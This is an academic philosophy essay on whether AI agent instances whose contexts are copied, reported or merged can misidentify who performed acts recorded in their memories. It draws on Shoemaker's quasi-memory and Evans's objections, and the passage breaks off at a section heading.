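# Can an AI agent misidentify who acted in its own memories? Immunity to error through misidentification and records shared between instances

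## What the immunity claim says, and how one instance comes to hold another's record

Many philosophers think that certain judgements people make about themselves are immune to error through misidentification. Someone who feels a toothache and says "I have a toothache" may be wrong in some way, but it seems he cannot be right that somebody has a toothache and wrong only about who has it. Philosophers have made the same claim about memory. A woman who remembers shouting at a neighbour may have the words or the year wrong, but on this view she cannot remember the shouting accurately and be mistaken only about whether she was the one who shouted.

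AI agents are a possible problem for the claim about memory. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task with software tools, and its information about its own earlier acts is mostly stored text. Engineers copy, forward and merge that text between running copies of the same model, so one copy can report as its own an act that another copy performed. Whether this is the mistake philosophers ruled out depends on exactly which errors the immunity claim excludes.

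### Toothache and the broken arm

The idea goes back to the *Blue Book*, notes that Ludwig Wittgenstein dictated to his Cambridge students in the 1930s. Wittgenstein distinguishes the "use as object" of the word "I", with examples such as "My arm is broken" and "I have a bump on my forehead", from the "use as subject", with examples such as "I see so-and-so", "I try to lift my arm" and "I have toothache".

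Wittgenstein writes that statements of the object kind involve recognising a particular person, and recognition can fail. After an accident, a man might feel a pain in his arm and mistake his neighbour's broken arm for his own. Looking into a mirror, he might mistake a bump on his neighbour's forehead for one on his. With toothache there is nobody to recognise, and Wittgenstein calls the question "are you sure that it's you who have pains?" nonsensical. He compares the two uses to pinball, where failing to score is a hazard of the game but a machine that takes the penny and sends up no balls is not. None of his examples is a memory.

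The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker turned the contrast into a definition in his 1968 paper "Self-Reference and Self-Awareness", which Howell (2007) quotes in *Immunity to Error and Subjectivity*. A statement "a is F" is open to error through misidentification, relative to the term "a", if a speaker can know that some particular thing is F and yet wrongly assert "a is F" only because he mistakes that thing for the one "a" refers to. Otherwise, the statement is immune. In Howell's example, an aeroplane passenger smells something unpleasant and blames the man in front, when the smell comes from the man behind. The passenger knows that someone stinks but is wrong about who it is.

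In *The Misidentification of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, Wiseman (2019) argues that the *Blue Book* challenges the immunity thesis rather than stating it. *Wittgenstein and immunity to error through misidentification* (2025) defends the usual reading against her.

Judgements of the form "I was F" or "I did X" are self-ascriptions, which attribute a property or an act to oneself as "I". A judgement "I was F", made on certain grounds, is immune to error through misidentification when those grounds cannot give the judge knowledge that someone was F while his only mistake is thinking that it was himself. In Shoemaker's version of the error, the speaker knows that a particular thing is F. A wider notion, wh-misidentification, also covers a speaker who knows only that something or other is F.

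### Why the grounds matter

Overlooking the qualification "on certain grounds" causes a good deal of confusion, because the same sentence from the same speaker can have the immunity on one ground and lack it on another. Take "I was in Paris in 1998". If a man says this because he remembers walking along the Seine, his judgement has the immunity, on the usual view. Suppose instead that he does not remember any such trip, and says it because he found a photograph of a young man in front of Notre-Dame. If the young man is his brother, the speaker knows from the photograph that someone was in Paris and is wrong only about who it was.

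Howell illustrates this with a wristwatch. I can learn that I am wearing one by feeling the band tight around my wrist or by glancing down. If I feel the band, I may be wrong that it is a watch (it could be a bracelet), but I can hardly know from that feeling that someone is wearing a watch and still wonder who it is. If I glance down in a crowd, I may mistake another person's wrist for mine. Shoemaker calls this kind of immunity circumstantial because it depends on the basis of the judgement, and he reserves "absolute" for judgements that are immune whatever their basis.

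Testimony gives even less protection against misidentification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* entry describes a patient named Smith who overhears his analyst remark that Smith is jealous, and concludes that he himself is jealous. The name does fit him, but it fits other people too, and the analyst may have meant another Smith. The patient could not have made this kind of mistake if he had reached "I am jealous" by introspection.

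The immunity is also much narrower than infallibility. A person who mistakes a sensation of cold for pain is wrong when he says "I have a pain", but his mistake is about what the sensation is, not about whose it is. A defender of the immunity can therefore accept that people are often wrong about themselves.

Immunity to error through misidentification is also different from the fact that "I" always refers to whoever uses it. Howell describes a man who thinks he is facing a mirror, sees a well-dressed figure and judges "I am wearing an excellent suit". There is no mirror, and the figure is another man. The speaker's "I" refers to himself, and he knows that it does, but he has misidentified the wearer of the suit. Likewise, an agent that says "I did this" refers to itself even if another agent did it.

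The guarantee, where there is one, covers judgments about oneself as "I", but not judgments that pick out the same person in another way. Ismael, in *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media*, observes that someone who knows by introspection that she has a headache may not know that Jenann Ismael has one, even if she is Jenann Ismael, because she may have amnesia or be deluded about who she is. An agent that the surrounding software has named "worker-3", for example, could be in the same position. It might be right about what "I" did but not know what "worker-3" did, or the reverse.

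Shoemaker (1970) extends the immunity claim to memory by comparing two kinds of memory report. In one, I remember another person accurately but identify him as the wrong man, so my statement is false even though my memory is not at fault. In the other, I remember shouting. Shoemaker allows that I may misremember the incident, but he holds that if my memory of it is full and accurate, I cannot be mistaken in thinking that the person I remember shouting was me. He thinks memory has this immunity only as things actually are, not as a matter of logic, since there could be a state just like memory that left open whose past it was.

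Howell himself thinks the notion is overrated. He argues that the immunity is not special to the first person. Someone who looks into an aquarium and judges "That is a pink and gold blowfish" has it too, because if there turns out to be no "that", they have no reason left to think that something is a pink and gold blowfish. Howell concludes that the immunity cannot explain what is distinctive about knowing oneself. Even if he is right, "I ran the migration" could still have the immunity or lack it.

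### Three ways for "I did X" to be false

Suppose a man says "I locked the back door last night", and he did not. If his wife locked it and he credits himself with what she did, the error is "wrong doer". If he pulled the door shut without turning the key and now misdescribes what he did, the error is "wrong act". If he dreamt it and nobody went near the door, the error is "no act".

Only an error about who did X can be a misidentification, because the definition requires the judge to know that someone did X, and nobody can know what is false. If the door stayed unlocked all night, the man is wrong about the door, but he hasn't confused himself with another person.

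The labels sort mistakes by the grounds of the judgement, so knowing who locked the door is not enough to apply them. Suppose the wife locked the back door, the man closed a window at about the same time, and he now remembers closing the window as locking the door. His judgement comes from his own act, wrongly described, so this is wrong act. Or suppose he dreamt of locking the door on the night his wife locked it. A dream gives him no knowledge that anyone locked it, so there is no known locker for him to confuse with himself. Likewise, an agent that takes an act to be its own misidentifies who acted only if another instance performed it and the agent's grounds let it know that the act was done.

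### How an agent comes by its records

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, the weights, and a procedure that uses them to continue a text. An instance is one running copy of the model with its own context, the text it works from at a given moment. Many instances can run from the same weights at once. Their work does not change the weights, so the weights contain no record of what an instance did an hour ago.

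Ordinary software, called the harness, surrounds the model. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, an open-source framework for personal agents, and the general pattern it follows. The model writes a thought about what to do next, then an action, usually a call to some tool. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context as an observation, and the cycle repeats with the longer context. So an agent "runs" a command by writing it out for the harness to execute. In the common formats, the harness also labels each stretch of the context as coming from the user, the model or a tool. The label on the model's output usually does not name the instance that wrote it.

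Zhu and colleagues point out that each new task begins with a fresh context. Anything an agent is to retain between tasks must be stored outside the context, and the harness loads a selection of it when the next task starts. Here, a record is any stored text about past acts that an agent later receives, such as a transcript, log, summary, or memory file.

Long tasks raise a different difficulty because they fill up the context. The standard remedy is compaction, in which a model replaces the long history with a shorter summary from which the agent continues. Zhu and colleagues say that a good compaction preserves the constraints still in force, the open decisions and the state of completed tasks, and discards the exploratory work behind them. Their list does not include who completed the tasks. That omission is sensible for an agent working alone, since it completed them all itself.

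They acknowledge that a compaction that misrepresents the outcome of a subtask corrupts everything the agent builds on it. Nothing flags the error, and the agent cannot recover the original history once it is gone. Compaction can easily produce the mistakes from the previous section. If an agent rehearsed a database change in test mode and the summary contains only "ran the database change", its later "I ran the change" is a case of wrong act. If the summariser invented the entry, it is a case of no act. Neither mistake involves confusing one instance with another.

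That confusion requires more than one instance, and many systems now use several. They split a large job between an orchestrator, an instance that hands out tasks, and subagents, instances that each carry out one task and report back. In SemaClaw, a model first draws up a graph of subtasks and their dependencies, and a conventional scheduler then works through it. Zhu and colleagues complain that in many existing frameworks the supposed orchestrator ends up doing most of the reasoning itself, which they call pseudo-orchestration. An orchestrator that says "I did it" is therefore making a claim that is plausible on its face, because orchestrators often do the work themselves.

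Two other features of SemaClaw matter for telling instances apart. A file named SOUL.md defines the agent's persona and keeps it stable across sessions. Two instances of one agent that load the same file get the same description of themselves, so the persona can't show which of them did what. SemaClaw also isolates users from one another. Zhu and colleagues treat any leak of context or memory between users of a shared system as both a correctness failure and a security failure. But designers also share records between instances on purpose, as in all the cases below.

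### The fork, the report and the merge

An online shop wants to change how its database stores delivery addresses. This requires a migration, a script that alters the structure of a database and moves the existing data to fit. At 14:02, instance A writes the command `migrate up 0042`, the harness executes it, and the migration works. An hour later, the shop's owner asks instance B, which runs from the same model, how the job is going. B's answer includes the sentence "I ran the migration."

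B did not write the command. B also uses "ran" strictly, to mean that it issued the command itself, whereas a manager may say "I built that bridge" when his firm built it. It is disputed whether B's "I" refers to the instance or to something larger, so "A" and "B" here only distinguish instances. The cases differ in the record from which B speaks.

In the fork, A receives the job, runs the migration and carries on until 14:10, when the harness copies its whole context and starts B from the copy so that two lines of work can proceed in parallel. A goes on to write release notes, and B gets the instruction "Check the order index." Above that instruction, B's context is identical to A's at 14:10. It includes the sentence "I'll run the migration now", the command, the tool's output "0042 applied, 18,204 rows moved, 0 errors", and the sentence "The migration is done." The harness has labelled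 both sentences as the model's own earlier output, and nothing in the copied text indicates that it was copied.

In the report, B is the orchestrator and A its subagent. B writes a task, "Run migration 0042 on the orders database and tell me the result", and the harness starts A with that task and a fresh context. A does the work and sends back a message. The harness puts the message into B's context as follows:

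> Result from subagent db-worker: I ran the migration. 0042 applied, 18,204 rows moved, 0 errors.

The "I" in this message refers to A. B's context also contains the task B wrote, so besides the first-person sentence, B has two pieces of text relevant to who did the work.

In the merge, neither instance gives the other orders. A and B work on the same project and keep notes in one shared file, each in the first person and without signing. A writes:

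> 14:02. I ran migration 0042 on the orders database. 18,204 rows moved.

B, which has spent the same half hour on the shop's website, writes:

> 14:05. I changed the order form to use the new address fields.

The file grows, and the harness has a model compact it. The two entries come out as one sentence:

> So far I have run migration 0042 on the orders database (18,204 rows moved) and changed the order form to use the new address fields.

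B's context has meanwhile been cleared, and B resumes work by reading this summary. The sentence has one "I" and two verbs, and B did what the second verb describes.

Each case has a twin in which the instance that says "I ran the migration" did run it. In the fork, if the harness had sent "Check the order index" to A instead, A would have worked from exactly the text that B has, and the claim would have been true. In the merge's twin, B did both jobs in one afternoon and wrote both entries, and compaction could have produced the same summary, word for word. The report's twin has different text, because an orchestrator that had run the migration itself would find the command among its own earlier output, with no subagent named. If the harness later compacts B's context into a summary that keeps "ran migration 0042, 18,204 rows moved" and drops "db-worker", that difference disappears.

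## Shoemaker's view: memory is immune only as a matter of fact

The same text leads an instance to say "I ran the migration" in both the fork and its twin, and whether the sentence is true depends only on the text's history. Shoemaker imagined people in much the same position in his 1970 paper *Persons and Their Pasts*. He argues that people are safe from mistaking another person's acts for their own only because of how the world happens to be.

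### A state just like memory

Shoemaker thinks that memory judgements inherit their immunity from judgements people could have made at the time. If a man knows that someone is shouting just from doing it, he cannot be wrong that the person shouting is himself. So he cannot make that mistake when he later remembers shouting. Where the mistake was possible at the time, it remains possible afterwards. Suppose a man sees someone blush in a mirror, takes the face for his own, and says a year later "I blushed when Jones said that." The face may have been his twin's, and then he would be wrong even if he remembered what he saw in the mirror perfectly.

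Memory can preserve the immunity only if the person who remembers is the person who was there. Under what Shoemaker calls the previous awareness condition, a person remembers an event only if he himself was aware of it when it happened. Shoemaker then asks why the condition holds. There may be a deep reason why nobody could know a past he did not live through in the way he remembers his own. Or the condition may hold only because we don't call a state "remembering" unless the past was the rememberer's own.

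The rule "whatever I remember doing, I did" gives little protection against error if it is true only because of what "remember" means. Someone with a vivid impression of shouting can't use it to establish that they shouted, because the impression might not count as remembering. In the same way, a club that counts people as members only while their fees are paid can truthfully say that no member owes it money, but a doorman can't use that to work out whether a particular man has paid.

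So Shoemaker drops the stipulation and keeps everything else. The result is quasi-memory, a state that is caused by a past experience or act in the same way as memory but leaves open whose past it was. A quasi-memory is not inferred from a diary or a photograph. It has to correspond to how the event appeared to someone who was aware of it, but that person need not be the one who has the quasi-memory now. Ordinary memory is the special case where they are the same person.

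Shoemaker distinguishes remembering an act "from the inside", as the person doing it, from remembering it "from the outside", as an onlooker. As things are, anyone who remembers an act from the inside did it, but this doesn't follow for quasi-memory. Someone could quasi-remember from the inside shouting at a neighbour, be right about every word, and be wrong only in thinking that he was the one who shouted. He could also quasi-remember his own acts as a bystander saw them, so he could mistake a lookalike in such a memory for himself.

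The immunity of "I shouted" is therefore de facto, not logical. The error is possible, but it does not occur because every quasi-memory that anyone actually has is a memory. Morgan, in *Memory without identity*, compares this to the Moon's de facto immunity from the spread of Covid-19. The Moon has no resistance to the disease, but it currently lacks the conditions for an outbreak.

The argument depends on quasi-memory being a source of knowledge, because a person can misidentify who did something only if he knows that someone did it. Shoemaker introduces quasi-memory as a kind of knowledge and asks the reader to suppose, for the moment, that it is possible. The philosopher Gareth Evans later rejected this, holding that such a state is an illusion about oneself.

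Derek Parfit illustrated the supposition with an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. When she wakes, she seems to remember crossing a paved square and looking over the water at a white church under a dark cloud, and she recognises the place as Venice. Jane has never been to Italy, but Paul often goes there. Parfit thinks she should conclude that she quasi-remembers something Paul saw, rather than that she has been to Venice or that the impression is a delusion.

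If Jane had known nothing of the surgery and had said "I have been to Venice", she would have made the error Shoemaker describes. Parfit's Jane avoids it because she knows about the surgery and about Paul's travels. The case is therefore less decisive than it looks, since she may know that somebody saw the church partly because of these other facts. Evans disagrees with Shoemaker's defenders about what she could know from the impression alone.

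### The circle in Locke's account of a person

Shoemaker also introduced quasi-memory to address a dispute about personal identity. John Locke described a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. Later philosophers developed this into the theory that memory makes someone today the same person as someone in the past. Bishop Joseph Butler objected that "consciousness of personal identity presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity".

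Shoemaker explains the charge with the word "red". If someone knows a thing to be red, then it is red, but this is useless as a definition of "red" because it uses the word it is supposed to explain. The same goes for "if she remembers doing it, she is the person who did it". If remembering an act requires having done it, we must know whether she did it before we can call her state a memory.

Quasi-memory avoids the circularity because we can call a state a quasi-memory without determining whose past it was. Roache (2006), in *A defence of quasi-memory*, points out that my quasi-memory of doing something lets me infer that somebody did it, but not that I did. A memory theory of identity still has to settle whether that somebody was me, without assuming what it sets out to explain.

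Shoemaker answers it by looking at causes. He finds that quasi-memory with no causal requirement would be nearly useless. Someone who quasi-remembered an explosion in New York could not rule out that it had happened in an exact duplicate of New York in some remote part of the universe, since nothing would tie his impression to a particular place. So Shoemaker requires that the past experience produce the quasi-memory through the kind of causal chain that produces ordinary memories. If that chain has not divided or merged with anyone else's, he says, the person who quasi-remembers doing the act is the person who did it.

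Shoemaker tests this on an imagined brain transplant. Surgeons put Brown's brain into Robinson's body, and the man who wakes up, called Brownson, describes Brown's past. We can establish that Brown's experiences caused these reports without first deciding who Brownson is. We know that memory depends on the brain, and we have reason to think that if Brown's life had gone differently, Brownson would now be describing a different past. Since nobody else's memories are linked to Brown's life in this way, we can conclude that Brownson is Brown.

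Later memory theorists, including Parfit, adopted quasi-memory for the same reason. They also allow the memory links to overlap, as *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* explains. So an old woman who has forgotten her tenth birthday can still be the girl who had it, if she remembers being thirty and at thirty she remembered the birthday.

Not everyone thinks this answers Butler. John McDowell has argued that the newer accounts face the same kind of objection, and Buford (2009), in *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory*, defends them against him. Marya Schechtman doubts that a memory could survive transfer to another person, because its content depends partly on its place in the rest of a person's psychology. *Further thoughts on memory* replies that content depends instead on a person's relations to their physical and social surroundings, and that cases of people who divide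 suggest that quasi-memory is possible. Schechtman's worry is strongest for Jane, who receives a few of Paul's memories among thousands of her own. It is much weaker where the whole psychology is duplicated, and in the fork the harness copies the whole context.

### An identity nobody reasons from

An obvious objection to Shoemaker is that people who remember shouting do not infer that they shouted by first identifying themselves as the person whose past the memory comes from. If they never make this identification, it is hard to see how they could misidentify the shouter.

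Annalisa Coliva, Crispin Wright and Manuel García-Carpintero answer that a judgement can depend on an identity even if the judge does not reason from it. In *Error through misidentification* (2006), Coliva distinguishes two kinds of immunity to reconcile Shoemaker with Evans. She agrees with Evans that the rememberer does not reason from an identity, and with Shoemaker that the judgement could still fail because an identity is false.

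Such an identity is a background presupposition, a proposition that the judge does not reason from but that the judgement's justification depends on. In Wright's example from perception, someone looks out of the window and judges that there is a jay in the crab apple tree. He does not reason from the proposition that his eyes are working, or that nobody has painted a jay on the glass, but if he doubted either, he would have to doubt that what he sees justifies his judgement. For a memory judgement, the corresponding proposition is "I am the person from whose past this memory comes".

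Morgan's *Thinking about the body as subject* (2018) uses an example of Coliva's to show how far in the background the assumption of identity is. A man might infer that his aunt Miriam is wearing a red hat from the premises that the woman over there is wearing one and that she is Miriam. More likely, he recognises his aunt at once and mentions the identity only if someone asks how he knows. But if someone asked how he knows that he was once on a ship, he would say that he remembers it, without mentioning an identity.

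Coliva and Wright therefore need a test for presuppositions that people never mention. In Coliva's version, a judgement presupposes a proposition only if a rational person with the relevant concepts would be prepared to withdraw the judgement if the proposition came into question. Wright asks instead whether someone who doubted the proposition would doubt that his experience justified the judgement.

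Suppose a doctor tells a patient that surgeons may have given her another person's memory traces, possibly including the trip to Scotland she seems to remember. If she takes the warning seriously, she should stop saying "I was in Scotland" on the basis of that memory. She may still say it on the basis of the train ticket she kept, because the test concerns only the judgement based on memory. By this test, that judgement depends on her being the person who made the trip. Because she might not be that person, the judgement is open in principle to error through misidentification. Morgan objects that the same test would make even "I am in pain" open to such error.

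García-Carpintero has defended this side of the dispute twice. In *De se thoughts and immunity to error through misidentification* (2018), he argues against what he calls the Simple Account, which he attributes to Evans. It holds that a judgement is immune simply because it does not rest on an identity. He thinks an adequate explanation also needs a theory of how people think about themselves as themselves. In *Memory-based reference and immunity to error through misidentification* (2024), he says that two decades of research on memory have brought new arguments on both sides, and he defends Shoemaker's claim that memory judgements are only de facto immune against several of the recent objections.

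### What keeps human memories apart

Two facts protect human beings from misidentifying who acted in their memories. The first is that each person has one body, and the traces of what he does stay in it. Nobody copies his brain, so no second person has the same memories. The second is that a person can get a memory of doing something only by having done it. I can learn of other people's acts by watching them or hearing about them, but then I know of them from the outside.

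Shoemaker imagines a world where the second fact doesn't hold. Memories there are stored chemically in the blood, and a patient who receives a transfusion sometimes quasi-remembers, from the inside, a few things the donor did. He compares the patient's past to a river with small tributaries. Neither fact is a logical truth, but both are so dependable in our world that people need no justification for using "I" when they report what they remember.

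Copying a context removes the first protection, because two instances then have the same record of the same act, and each is in the position of having performed it. Merging notes removes the second, because one instance's acts enter another's record in the first person, through the same channel as the other instance's own acts.

Software can also lose track of a source when there is only one assistant. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes a case in which an assistant made a suggestion and the user, without accepting it, asked about a passport instead. LangMem, a tool that writes memories for agents, stored the suggestion as the user's preference. When the user later asked to buy another audiobook, all four agents in the experiment followed the stored preference without checking. Nobody had held that preference, so this was not a misidentification in the strict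 sense, and it did not confuse one instance with another. But the same kind of loss matters in a merge, where the text of an entry is kept without a record of whose it was.

### The fork: two instances with one past

The fork needs separate treatment because A and B share a past. Until 14:10 there was one line of work, which included the migration. After that, A writes release notes that never enter B's context, so B won't mistake them for its own work.

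Shoemaker discusses a man called Jones who splits in two like an amoeba. Both of the resulting men, Jones I and Jones II, quasi-remember Jones's acts from the inside. They cannot both be Jones, because then they would be the same man, and they are two. Any objection to calling one of them Jones applies equally to the other. According to Shoemaker, each can say at most "I am Jones if anyone now alive is".

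A stands out from B because the harness went on treating it as the same job. A ran the migration and carried on, while B started eight minutes later from a copy. This may seem to settle which of them ran it, since photocopying a diary does not make it doubtful who wrote it. But a man whose brain was copied in his sleep could still point to his old body, and it is much less clear what A could point to, because both instances continue from the same text with the same weights. If the harness had stopped A at 14:10 and started two copies, the case would match Jones's exactly, and each instance would still work from the same text as it does now.

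For Shoemaker, an undivided causal chain is sufficient for being the same person. The chain from the migration to A's present state divided at 14:10, as did the chain to B's. Taken strictly, the condition therefore no longer guarantees that even A is right when it later claims to have run the migration. I think most people would still say that A ran it, but they would be relying on the continuity of the running job rather than on the memory link that Shoemaker uses.

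If A ran the migration, B's claim is a clear example of Shoemaker's error. B is right about the command, the time, the 18,204 rows and the absence of errors, and wrong only about who ran it. Nothing in the transcript is misleading. Shoemaker observes that a person who made this mistake would not have misrecognised anybody. The person's mistake would be to believe that the chain behind the memory had never divided, and a memory of the act could not include whether it had. B is in the same position, because the harness made the copy after the last line of the text that B inherited.

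B's claim "I ran the migration" presupposes "I am the instance whose work this transcript records". If the shop's owner tells B that the harness copied B's context from another instance at 14:10, B should withdraw the claim in the strict sense of having issued the command. It can still say that the instance it was copied from ran the migration.

Shoemaker doubts that strict identity would matter much to people who divide. He finds it incredible that someone who quasi-remembers doing something cruel should feel no remorse on learning that, because of a split, another person quasi-remembers it too. He suggests that if people often divided, either the concept of a person or concepts such as pride and remorse would have to change. On this view, B has some claim to the migration after the fork, because it inherited the reasoning that led to it as well as the record of the result. Whether that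 makes B's "I" correct depends on what the word refers to.

### The report and the merge

The report does not fit Shoemaker's account, at least at first. He holds that only some causal chains from a past experience produce quasi-memory. Suppose I witness something, tell you about it and then forget it completely, and you later tell me what I told you. My knowledge comes from my own experience, but I do not remember the event. B knows about the migration because A sent a message about it, so B does not quasi-remember running it. If B takes the "I" in the message to refer to itself, it makes an ordinary mistake about testimony, like the patient who overheard that "Smith" was jealous.

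Compaction can change this if the summary drops "db-worker" and so lists A's act among B's own. The case is then much like the merge.

One of Shoemaker's arguments closely fits the merge. If someone says "I remember doing one thing and then another", it makes no sense to grant that his memory is accurate and still ask whether the same person did both. With quasi-memory, that question does make sense. Suppose a woman posts a letter while quasi-remembering, from the inside, how her brother locked the front door a moment before. If a third person later quasi-remembers her state of mind at the letterbox, he will have the locking and then the posting as a single sequence from the inside. Each part is accurate, but the brother locked the door, the woman posted the letter, and the third person did neither. "So far I have run migration 0042 and changed the order form" combines A's act and B's in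 the same way.

B's access to the migration is also no worse than its access to its own work on the website. In both cases, an instance acted and wrote a first-person note, a model summarised the note, and B read the summary. Anyone who says that B remembers changing the order form therefore needs a reason to deny that it at least quasi-remembers running the migration. Someone who thinks that reading a record is never remembering has such a reason, but must also deny that B remembers changing the order form.

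The test has an awkward result here. Suppose the owner tells B that another instance wrote one of the two entries. B cannot tell which, because the summary uses one "I" for both and B's context has been cleared, so it should withdraw both claims, including the true one that it changed the order form. In the fork, the doubt would lead B to withdraw only a claim that was false on the strict reading.

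Shoemaker thought that even in a world with tributaries, people would keep some special access to their own pasts. A person's own memories would have to outnumber those from any one tributary, since otherwise the tributary would be the main stream. So without evidence to the contrary, anyone who quasi-remembered an act from the inside could assume that he was more likely than any other given person to have done it. An instance reading a shared file can't always assume this. If A had written forty entries and B two, then by Shoemaker's reasoning A's work would be the main stream, and an instance that knew its past only from that file would have a better claim to be A's continuation than B's. If each had written one entry, as in the merge, neither line would be the main stream.

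### From an imagined error to an actual one

Shoemaker assumed that in the actual world the causal chains behind memories do not branch or merge. Memory's de facto immunity depends on that assumption, which still holds for human beings but fails for agents whose harness copies their contexts or pools their notes. So if a transcript or summary can do for an agent what a memory trace does for a person, agents actually make the error that Shoemaker only imagined. In the merge case, an instance has an accurate record of a real act and is wrong only in thinking that the act was its own.

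According to Shoemaker, a person who quasi-remembered an act could also dismiss the worry that someone else did it, by relying on his general knowledge that such chains seldom or never divide. An agent in a system that routinely forks contexts lacks this knowledge, and if it knows how its harness works, it has a reason for doubt even if no one has mentioned a copy. By Coliva's test, it should then hesitate to say "I ran the migration" from the transcript alone, even when it did run it. An instance working alone in a system that never copies or merges records can rely on the presumption much as people do.

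## Evans's view: a false memory is an illusion about oneself

In *The Varieties of Reference*, published posthumously in 1982, Gareth Evans rejected Shoemaker's assumption that quasi-memory can give knowledge of another person's past. Evans thinks that even if surgeons could move a memory trace from one head to another, the patient would gain a false impression of his own past rather than any knowledge of the donor.

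### What a memory represents

Evans's premise concerns the content of a memory, meaning how the past must have been for the memory to be accurate. *Remember me?* (Salje 2024) reports Evans's conclusion that a person who seems to remember an act always seems to remember it as his own. A man who seems to remember shouting seems to remember himself shouting, not a shout by some unspecified person. If he never shouted, the impression is false, even if someone else did.

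Salje illustrates the dispute with a transplant. Earl once stood in the Sagrada Familia in Barcelona and looked up at its coloured windows. Neuroscientists graft the parts of his brain that store the experience into Larry, who has never been to Barcelona. Larry wakes with a vivid impression of sunlight streaming through high windows and judges "I was in the Sagrada Familia". For Shoemaker, Larry knows that someone was there but wrongly takes that person to be himself. For Evans, the impression falsely represents Larry as having been there, so Larry is thinking about the right person but is wrong about where that person has been.

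Evans argues that Shoemaker can't avoid this by defining quasi-memory as neutral about whose past it was, because the definition doesn't settle what memory states represent. If ordinary memories represent the person who has them, so does a state that is otherwise just like them, and the state the surgeons gave Larry produces illusions about him.

Suppose a friend whom Larry trusts tells him only, "You were never in that church." Larry might retreat to the weaker claim that someone was there. Evans calls such a retreat a "shot in the dark". Larry's only reason for thinking that anybody was in the church was an impression that he was. The man who found a photograph of his brother in front of Notre-Dame has better grounds. If he learns that he is not the young man in the picture, he can still see that somebody stood there.

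If the surgeons tell Larry what they did, he can still work out that Earl saw the windows and what they looked like. But he is then using his impression as evidence, much as a doctor uses an X-ray, and he needs the surgeons' word to interpret it. Evans's defenders can describe Parfit's Jane, who knew about her operation and about Paul's trips to Venice, in the same way.

The premise about content is plausible. Salje notes that memory impressions don't seem neutral about whose past they present, and that even philosophers who reject the immunity of memory judgements tend to agree. Psychologists widely treat reference to oneself as a mark of episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's past. But Salje thinks Evans's explanation is only one of several, because she considers it unsettled whom Larry's "I" refers to. Hamilton's *Memory and self-consciousness* (2009) also defends the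 immunity, by extending Wittgenstein's "use as subject" to memory judgements.

A neurological case counts against the premise. Klein and Nichols, in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, describe a patient who accurately remembers scenes from his past but lacks the sense that these memories are his own. They propose that the sense of being the same person as someone in the past has two components, one that supplies a memory's content and one that produces the feeling of "mineness". If so, the content might not include the self, and a memory could be accurate while leaving open whose past it was. Evans's defenders can answer that the patient has lost a feeling about his memories, but that they still represent what they did before. One case can't establish which description is right, but it shows that how a memory feels is weak evidence for what it represents.

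### The itch and the pain

Coliva and Wright treat an identity as presupposed if doubting it would make a rational person withdraw the judgement. Morgan defends Evans by arguing that this test proves too much.

Someone who judges that "the kettle is hot" can be asked whether the kettle is the thing whose heat led to this judgement. If they take the question seriously, they will stop being sure that the kettle is hot. By the test, the judgement therefore presupposes that the kettle is the thing whose heat led to it. The same reasoning applies to "I am in pain" and to any other judgement that a particular thing has some property. If the test makes all these judgements depend on an identity, it can't reveal anything special about memory.

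Morgan adds a case that nobody would call misidentification. A woman has an itch, mistakes it for a pain and judges "I am in pain". Another person's pain causes her itch. In a version by the philosopher Joel Smith, the other person presses a button whenever he is in pain, and the button makes her itch. So someone is in pain, and his pain leads to her judgement, but she has confused an itch with a pain, not herself with him. Morgan agrees that the case is trivial, and he thinks transplanted memories are just as trivial. In both, another person's state causes a false judgement about oneself.

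Shoemaker's defenders can point to a difference between the two cases. Larry's impression matches the church in many details, and if Earl had seen something else, Larry would now seem to remember something else. The woman's itch shares only its timing with the pain, and she arrives at "pain" only through her own mistake. So it is easier to believe that Larry has received some of Earl's knowledge. This weakens the itch as a direct argument that Larry learns nothing about anyone else, but the test still fails because it treats the two cases alike.

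### What the objector adds

Morgan uses the Warren Commission, the official inquiry into the assassination of President Kennedy, to explain why the test goes wrong. The Commission concluded that there was exactly one gunman and that he had no ties to any intelligence service. If a reader accepts both conclusions and then hears from a trustworthy critic that "the person who shot Kennedy was really an agent of the CIA", he gives up the belief that the gunman had no such ties. He still has reason to believe that there was exactly one gunman, but part of that reason is now the critic's word, because the phrase "the person who shot Kennedy" takes for granted that one person did it.

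Linguists call this a semantic presupposition. It remains when the speaker denies the sentence or turns it into a question. Someone who asks "Was the person who shot Kennedy a CIA agent?" also assumes there was a single gunman.

Suppose a woman remembers being on a ship, and someone she trusts tells her, "You are not the person from whose past your memory comes." She should stop saying that she was on a ship. She may also conclude that the person from whose past the memory comes was on a ship. But her memory alone doesn't support that conclusion, which also depends on the speaker's unstated assumption that there is such a person. Morgan thinks this is easy to miss because people notice what a speaker asserts more readily than what he takes for granted. He follows the philosopher Aidan McGlynn in requiring that a person's original evidence support the weaker claim without help from the evidence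 that overturned the stronger one.

So Morgan accepts the test for some presuppositions. If someone casts doubt on whether the woman's memory is working properly, she should withdraw her claim, and the doubt gives her no information about anyone else. Her judgement therefore really depends on the presupposition that her memory is working properly.

Morgan considers an objector who might reply that the doubt should be understood neutrally, leaving open whether the memory comes from anyone's past at all. Morgan answers that the word "the" in "the person from whose past" rules this out. This answer seems to rest too much on one word, since the objector could say instead, "This memory may not come from your past." But the new wording doesn't help the objector. A woman told only this can't tell whether her impression comes from another passenger, a film or a dream, so if she insisted that someone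 was on a ship, she would be taking what Evans calls a shot in the dark.

Alternatively, the objector might claim only that she would withdraw "I was on a ship", without claiming that she would know anything about another passenger. Morgan replies that without such knowledge there is no misidentification. He also rejects a separate argument, based on wh-misidentification, for Shoemaker's conclusion.

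Morgan thinks the debate about memory also bears on what the self is. Philosophers who hold that memory judgements could involve misidentification usually think the same of bodily self-knowledge, such as knowing without looking that one is doubled over. They usually make an exception for judgements about one's own mind, such as "I am in pain". If only those judgements have logical immunity, someone might conclude that the self is basically a mind. Coliva calls this a non sequitur. Morgan denies that the judgements differ in this way. He agrees that the conclusion wouldn't strictly follow if they did, but he thinks that people who identify the self with a living human animal would then need some other explanation of the difference.

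### How the self gets into a memory

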